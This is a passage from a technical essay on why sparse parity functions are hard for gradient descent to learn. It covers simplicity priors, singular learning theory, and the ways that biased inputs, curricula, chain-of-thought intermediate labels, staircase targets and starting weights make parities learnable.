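This comparison holds only in part for the small random network. An unused unit leaves its 100 input weights free, like the bits after a program's end. But a unit that helps compute a sparse parity must have 94 of its weights set to zero, so ignoring an input constrains a weight. In *some afaik-open problems relating to bridging parametrized bayes with sth like solomonoff*, Hänni lists two steps that the argument still lacks. The first is to show that a uniform choice among circuits up to some size favours simple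 functions in the right way. The second is to derive such a choice from random weights. Hänni's later theorem with Vaintrob makes some progress on the second step, for one scaling of the network.

Hänni and Vaintrob mainly object that local search doesn't sample the parameter space evenly. Hänni points out that evolution has struggled to find the wheel, though the idea is simple, and that networks struggle to learn parity, though linear algebra solves it easily. Vaintrob argues that training favors the most efficient solution it can reach by a small change to what the network already does, and that a function is learnable only if a series of such changes connects it to a typical starting point. Bushnaq agrees that SGD doesn't sample from the prior and calls his account a simplified first approximation. The remaining disagreement is about how much that approximation explains.

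They also differ over the role of *singular learning theory*, which studies how the geometry of the parameter space affects Bayesian learning. In this theory, the volume of the region where the loss is within ε of its minimum shrinks roughly as ε^c, where c is the *learning coefficient*. A smaller c means that more of the nearby weights work almost equally well. Bushnaq wanted to restate the theory's ideas in terms of program length. Lucius and colleagues mention an earlier result that the coefficient is, in a certain sense, a lower bound on Kolmogorov complexity for noisy Turing machines. On such machines a short program guarantees a small coefficient, but the converse doesn't hold.

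Vaintrob sees the theory as a more detailed description of the Bayesian prior, and thinks that what SGD can find matters more. Parity supports him. The learning coefficient describes the loss near a solution, but parity is hard to learn because the loss is almost flat far away from one. A small coefficient also doesn't always mean that a function is simple, because the coefficient depends on how the network's weights map to functions. Someone could build a network in which most weight settings compute one particular random truth table, which would then have a small coefficient without being simple in any other sense.

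*The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* proposes that SGD learns whatever reduces the loss soonest. If so, it should end up with several partial solutions side by side instead of one short program. The post reports a test of this on images that each combined a handwritten digit with a pattern. The digit and the pattern in each image had the same label, so either was enough to classify it. A learner that looked for the shortest rule would need only one of them, but the network learned both at comparable rates.

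Learning both methods reduces the loss. In the post's simplified example, each method identifies 90% of the pictures with certainty and guesses among ten labels on the rest. One method alone has an average loss of 0.1 × ln 10, or 0.23. If the two fail independently, together they have to guess on only 1% of the pictures, and the loss falls to 0.023. In the experiment, switching off one of the two methods also raised the loss about tenfold. The experiment shows that SGD doesn't minimise description length alone, but a learner that also optimised for accuracy could have kept both methods.

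Networks that learn to add numbers modulo a prime are evidence for both views. Such a network represents numbers as angles on a circle and adds the angles, which is a real algorithm and so supports program search. But it learns several copies of this circuit with different frequencies, although one frequency is enough in principle to identify the right answer. According to the post, these circuits often form in pairs or triples, which complicates its own theory that circuits appear one at a time.

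Sparse parity offers no partial solutions of this kind, so the low-hanging-fruit account correctly predicts that it is hard. The account explains less well how training eventually succeeds, because during the plateau that Barak and colleagues observed, SGD was already following a signal that hardly reduced the loss.

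## What makes the same parity learnable from fewer examples?

A learner that works with averages needs about 100 billion examples to find which six of 100 bits a parity depends on. If the input bits are biased coin flips instead of fair ones, about a thousand examples are enough. Biasing the bits doesn't change the function, so its Kolmogorov complexity stays the same. Adding labels for intermediate steps or extra terms to the target has an effect of similar size. All three changes let the learner detect when a guess is partly right, which it can't do with a plain parity on fair bits. Changing the starting weights also makes some parities of nearly all the bits learnable.

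The figures below are for 99% confidence and a simple learner that picks the bits with the strongest average correlation. The first row is the earlier estimate for the all-ones neuron. The second column leaves out the fixed part of the program.

| Training data, n = 100 and k = 6 | Bits to describe the target | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fair bits, final label only | 30.2 | About 100 billion |
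| Each bit is +1 in 92% of inputs | 30.2 | About 1,000 |
| Fair bits, with a label for every partial parity | 30.2 | 16 |
| Fair bits, with lower-order terms added to the target | 39.6 | About 200 |

### Biased inputs

Suppose the label is the three-bit parity y = z_1 z_2 z_3, and each bit is independently +1 with a probability of 75%, so its average is 0.5. When z_1 is +1, the label equals z_2 z_3, which averages 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the label is +1 in 62.5% of cases. When z_1 is −1, the label is +1 in only 37.5% of cases. For a bit outside the product, the label is +1 in 56.25% of cases whether that bit is +1 or −1. A learner can therefore recognise each relevant bit separately. If every bit were equally likely to be +1 or −1, all of these percentages would be 50%.

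In general, if every bit has an average of μ, the covariance between a relevant bit and the label of a k-bit parity is

μ^(k−1) − μ^(k+1),

and for an irrelevant bit it is zero. For k = 6 this is largest at μ = 0.845, where each bit is +1 in about 92% of inputs. The covariance is then 0.123, roughly ten thousand times the signal that the all-ones neuron gets from fair bits. The number of examples needed falls with the square of the signal, which accounts for the drop from 100 billion to about a thousand.

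The bias in the data makes the task slightly harder for the ideal learner. Two candidate sets that differ in one position now give different labels on only one input in seven, instead of one in two, so it takes more examples to rule out the wrong candidates. By the counting argument, the ideal learner needs 72 examples instead of 37. But the same bias reduces the number that an averaging learner needs by a factor of about a hundred million.

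### Easy examples first

In *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi study datasets in which only a fraction ρ of the inputs are biased towards +1 and the rest are uniform. They call the biased inputs sparse because they contain few −1s. Standard training draws batches from the whole dataset. A *curriculum* presents easier examples first, which here means training on the sparse inputs alone and then on everything. The sparse inputs can be found by counting the −1s in each input, without looking at its label. This took less than a second for ten million inputs of 100 bits.

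In their main proof, the first-layer weights start at zero and every hidden unit is active. The loss function is chosen to make the expected gradient on each weight proportional to the covariance above, so the relevant weights grow while the others stay near zero. The second layer is fitted afterwards on the whole dataset. For a fixed k, this takes a number of steps roughly proportional to n.

Without the curriculum, the sparse inputs hardly affect the average gradient when ρ is small. Abbe and colleagues prove that if k is at least 6 and ρ is about n^(−4.5), noisy gradient descent needs at least about n² steps on any fully connected network of similar size. At n = 100, about one input in a billion would be sparse, and the lower bound assumes batches of around 10^18 examples. The bound is on steps, and they have no matching lower bound on the number of examples.

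Their experiments use more realistic settings. A network with four hidden layers learned the product of five bits among 100, and each sparse input contained one −1 on average. When sparse inputs were very rare, standard training needed about a million examples, as many as it would need with no sparse inputs. This is far below the 100 million that n^(k−1) gives, probably because the network was wide and trained on the same data repeatedly. The curriculum saved the most data when 1% of the inputs were sparse. It then needed only 100,000 examples, about a thousand of them sparse, to learn parities of five, seven and ten bits. With standard training, the parities became harder to learn as k grew.

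The curriculum doesn't always help. It slowed training when half of the inputs were sparse, and it gave no benefit at μ = 0.02, where the "sparse" inputs are practically uniform. A stronger bias isn't always better either. For five bits, the covariance rises from 0.047 at μ = 0.5 to 0.125 at μ = 0.9, then falls to 0.037 at μ = 0.98, because bits that almost never change carry little information. Abbe and colleagues suggest that choosing μ = 1 − 1/k keeps the covariance from depending on k. By their formula it still shrinks roughly as 1/k, although this is a mild penalty compared with a power of n.

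An exact Bayesian learner would gain nothing from a curriculum, because its conclusions don't depend on the order of the examples. With gradient descent the order matters, so two runs that see the same data in different orders can need very different amounts of training.

Inputs in natural data are probably often biased, since few real features behave like independent fair coins. Sorting the data is an additional step that requires knowing which examples are easy. Abbe and colleagues compare the number of −1s to the length of a text, which other researchers have used to order training examples for language models.

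### Labels for intermediate steps

A network can also fail on a task whose parts are all easy. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017), the input is k small black-and-white images, each containing one straight line. An image counts as +1 if its line slopes upwards and −1 if it slopes downwards, and the label is the product of the k values. One network scored each image, and a second combined the scores.

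With only the final label, training worked for one or two images but made no progress with three, even after 20,000 steps. When the loss also included the correct value for each image, the same architecture learned within 2,500 steps for every number of images tested, up to four.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues attribute the failure to uninformative gradients rather than to local minima, where training gets stuck because every small change increases the loss. They measured the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio at the start of training and found it was extremely small with three or more images. They also prove, for an idealised version of the task, that the signal is at most of the order of (√(k log d / d))^k, where k is the number of images and d is the number of pixels in each. With 784 pixels, and the unknown constant set to 1, this falls from about 0.09 for one image to about 0.001 for four.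 These values aren't small enough to explain a complete failure at three images, so the measurements are better evidence.

For a sparse parity, the natural intermediate targets are *partial parities*, which start with the first relevant bit, then the parity of the first two, and so on up to all six. Each partial parity differs from the previous one exactly when the next relevant bit is 1. The learner can therefore test positions one at a time for the bit that always matches this change, since any other bit matches it only half the time. This replaces one search through 1.19 billion sets with six searches through at most 100 positions each, and 16 examples are enough for 99% confidence.

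### Partial parities as written reasoning

Language models can write out such steps before answering, a method called *chain of thought*. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention*, trained transformers on parities with and without the steps. If the parity is of bits 1, 2 and 4 and the input is 01010, the sequence with steps consists of the input, a separator, the partial parities 0 and 1, and the answer 0.

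With 30 input bits, the number of examples needed grew exponentially without the steps as k went from 1 to 4, but slowly with them. With 100 input bits, a one-layer transformer failed to learn parities of four or more bits from ten million examples. Given the steps, it learned every parity tested, from 20 bits up to all 100, and the number of examples it needed grew roughly in proportion to k.

A transformer's *attention* layer gives each position a weighted average of the positions before it. Wen and colleagues explain the result by how these weights change during training. The weights start out equal. The one input bit that determines the next partial parity correlates with it, and the layer after the attention learns this correlation. The gradient then shifts the attention towards that bit until it has almost all the weight, and only a two-bit XOR is left to learn. Without the intermediate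 steps, no single input bit correlates with the answer, so there is no correlation to guide the attention.

They also prove that a simplified transformer needs only about n examples with the steps, but a number exponential in k without them. The lower bound for training without the steps relies on limited memory, like the bounds of Raz and of Kol and colleagues. It applies only to networks with fewer than about nk/log n weights, which are far smaller than the networks people normally train. The result for training with the steps requires k to lie between n/log^5 n and n/log^4 n, and this range doesn't include k = 1 until n exceeds about 5,500. The experiments at n = 30 and n = 100 therefore support the same conclusion but don't test that result.

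Repetition can partly replace the steps. For a parity of six bits among 20, most of their transformers learned from the final labels of 10,000 examples, about 1% of all possible inputs, when allowed up to 1,000 passes. With the steps, five passes were enough. One of their transformers learned from 50,000 examples but failed with a million, and Edelman and colleagues and Paren also found that more data could hurt.

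### Errors in the chain

*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) arranges the partial parities as a tree. The relevant bits form pairs, the parities of those pairs form new pairs, and so on up to the full parity. The network has a separate output for each node of the tree, and a fixed function turns the average of two signs into their product, so the network only has to learn which two earlier values to combine at each node.

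The first result assumes *teacher forcing*, in which the network receives the correct earlier steps during training instead of its own attempts. With slightly more than n² examples, a single gradient update is then enough to learn any parity of k bits, where k is a power of two and n is large. Every node receives correct inputs, so the network can learn all the nodes at once.

Without teacher forcing, a mistake in an early step causes errors in every step that depends on it. Kim and Suzuki solve this by adding unlabelled inputs, which the network uses to check whether a level of the tree produces informative outputs. If it doesn't, a filter sets the later steps to zero. The network then learns one level per update, so it needs log2 k updates for a k-bit parity, or three for eight bits.

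Their experiments, on 64-bit inputs with 100,000 examples, show that both the labels and the control of errors matter. For a parity of 32 bits:

| Training method | Result |
|---|---|
| Final label only | No progress |
| Labels for all steps, network builds on its own outputs | Learned some steps, but never predicted the final label |
| Labels for all steps, with teacher forcing | Learned the parity |
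| Labels for all steps, with consistency checks | Learned the parity |

The proven advantage over training on final labels alone is much weaker than these results. With n^(11+ε) examples, for any ε > 0, their bound implies that a learner without intermediate labels needs more than about n^(ε/4) gradient evaluations. For n = 100 and ε = 1, that is about three evaluations with 10^24 examples, compared with one evaluation for a learner with intermediate labels. The bound becomes exponential only when the number of examples is also exponential. Like the bound of Edelman and colleagues, it assumes that an adversary chooses the errors in the gradients.

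Intermediate labels supply a lot of information about S, because whoever writes them must already know the six positions. Each label narrows down one position. The learner still has to find all six, but it avoids the hard part of the search, which is testing whole sets of positions at once.

People do produce data like this when they write worked solutions, proofs or commented code. Wen and colleagues found that the language model Qwen2-7B concentrated its attention on fewer words in school maths problems when the text included a worked solution, and that a version with further training on mathematics concentrated it even more. This suggests that each step of a real solution depends on only a few earlier parts, as in the parity data. But Wen and colleagues didn't measure whether this reduces the number of examples a model needs, and a model's attention is only indirect evidence of a text's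 structure.

### Staircases

Another way to give credit for partial progress is to add simpler terms to the target itself. Instead of the product z_1 z_2 z_3, let the network learn

z_1 + z_1 z_2 + z_1 z_2 z_3.

Bit 1 now correlates with the label directly, so gradient descent finds it first. Once the network's output depends on z_1, gradient descent can detect bit 2 through the second term, because the label multiplied by z_1 correlates with z_2. It then finds bit 3 in the same way. Such functions are called *staircases*.

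Emmanuel Abbe, Enric Boix-Adserà and Theodor Misiakiewicz generalised the idea in a measure called the *leap*. The leap is the largest number of new bits that any term adds when the target's terms are put in the order that makes learning easiest. A staircase has a leap of 1, and a k-bit parity has a leap of k because its only term contains all k bits. They conjecture that for a target with a fixed number of relevant bits, the running time of SGD grows as n^max(leap, 2), ignoring logarithmic factors, and they prove a version of this for some functions of Gaussian inputs. If the conjecture holds and each example takes about n operations, a staircase needs a number of examples roughly proportional to n, while a parity needs about n^(k−1).

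A staircase over the six relevant bits takes longer to describe than the parity does. Its program must store the order of the positions as well as the set, and there are 720 possible orders, which adds 9.5 bits to the original 30.2. The code for adding up the terms makes it slightly longer. Yet the staircase can be learned from fewer examples. About 200 are enough to find the positions one after another, and those positions determine the parity.

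Partial staircases help less. The sum of z_1 z_2 and the product of bits 1 to 6 has a leap of 4, because the second term adds four new bits at once. By the conjecture, learning it at n = 100 would take around a million examples instead of ten billion. Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi found that their curriculum hardly helped on a sum of this form with equal weights on both terms. It did help with the sum of a five-bit product and a six-bit product that shared those five bits. When the second product used six new bits, the curriculum helped only with the first product. They conclude that starting with sparse inputs mainly helps the network learn the smallest product faster.

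Whether natural data contain staircases depends on the task. A language model's training loss covers a huge number of predictions, and by learning the easy ones the model may well learn features that the hard ones also need. A task that provides only a final answer, without easier predictions that use the same features, is closer to a plain parity.

### Starting weights

Changing only the starting weights can be enough if the parity includes nearly all the bits. When 100 of 101 bits are relevant and the neuron again starts with all-ones weights, the earlier formula gives a gradient of 0.040 on the one irrelevant weight and 0.0004 in size on each of the others. These sizes match those for a two-bit parity, with the relevant and irrelevant bits swapped, so a few thousand examples are plenty to identify the irrelevant bit. If 50 of the 101 bits are relevant, however, the gradient on a relevant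 weight is only about 5 × 10^(−17).

This works because a sum of 101 signs equals 101 minus twice the number of −1s, so the neuron's weighted sum determines the parity of all the bits. Random starting weights of +1 and −1 preserve this property, up to a sign that is the same for every input. Gaussian weights destroy it, because the sum then depends on which bits are −1, not just how many.

Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues proved in 2025 that this difference carries over to training. Gradient descent on ordinary networks efficiently learns parities of nearly all the bits when the starting weights are +1 and −1. It fails when Gaussian noise of a large enough constant size is added to those weights, even though the inputs, labels and target are the same.

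This effect comes from the starting weights, which the network's builder chooses, and not from the data. That choice doesn't help with a six-bit parity, where the all-ones neuron already has weights of equal size and still needs around 100 billion examples.
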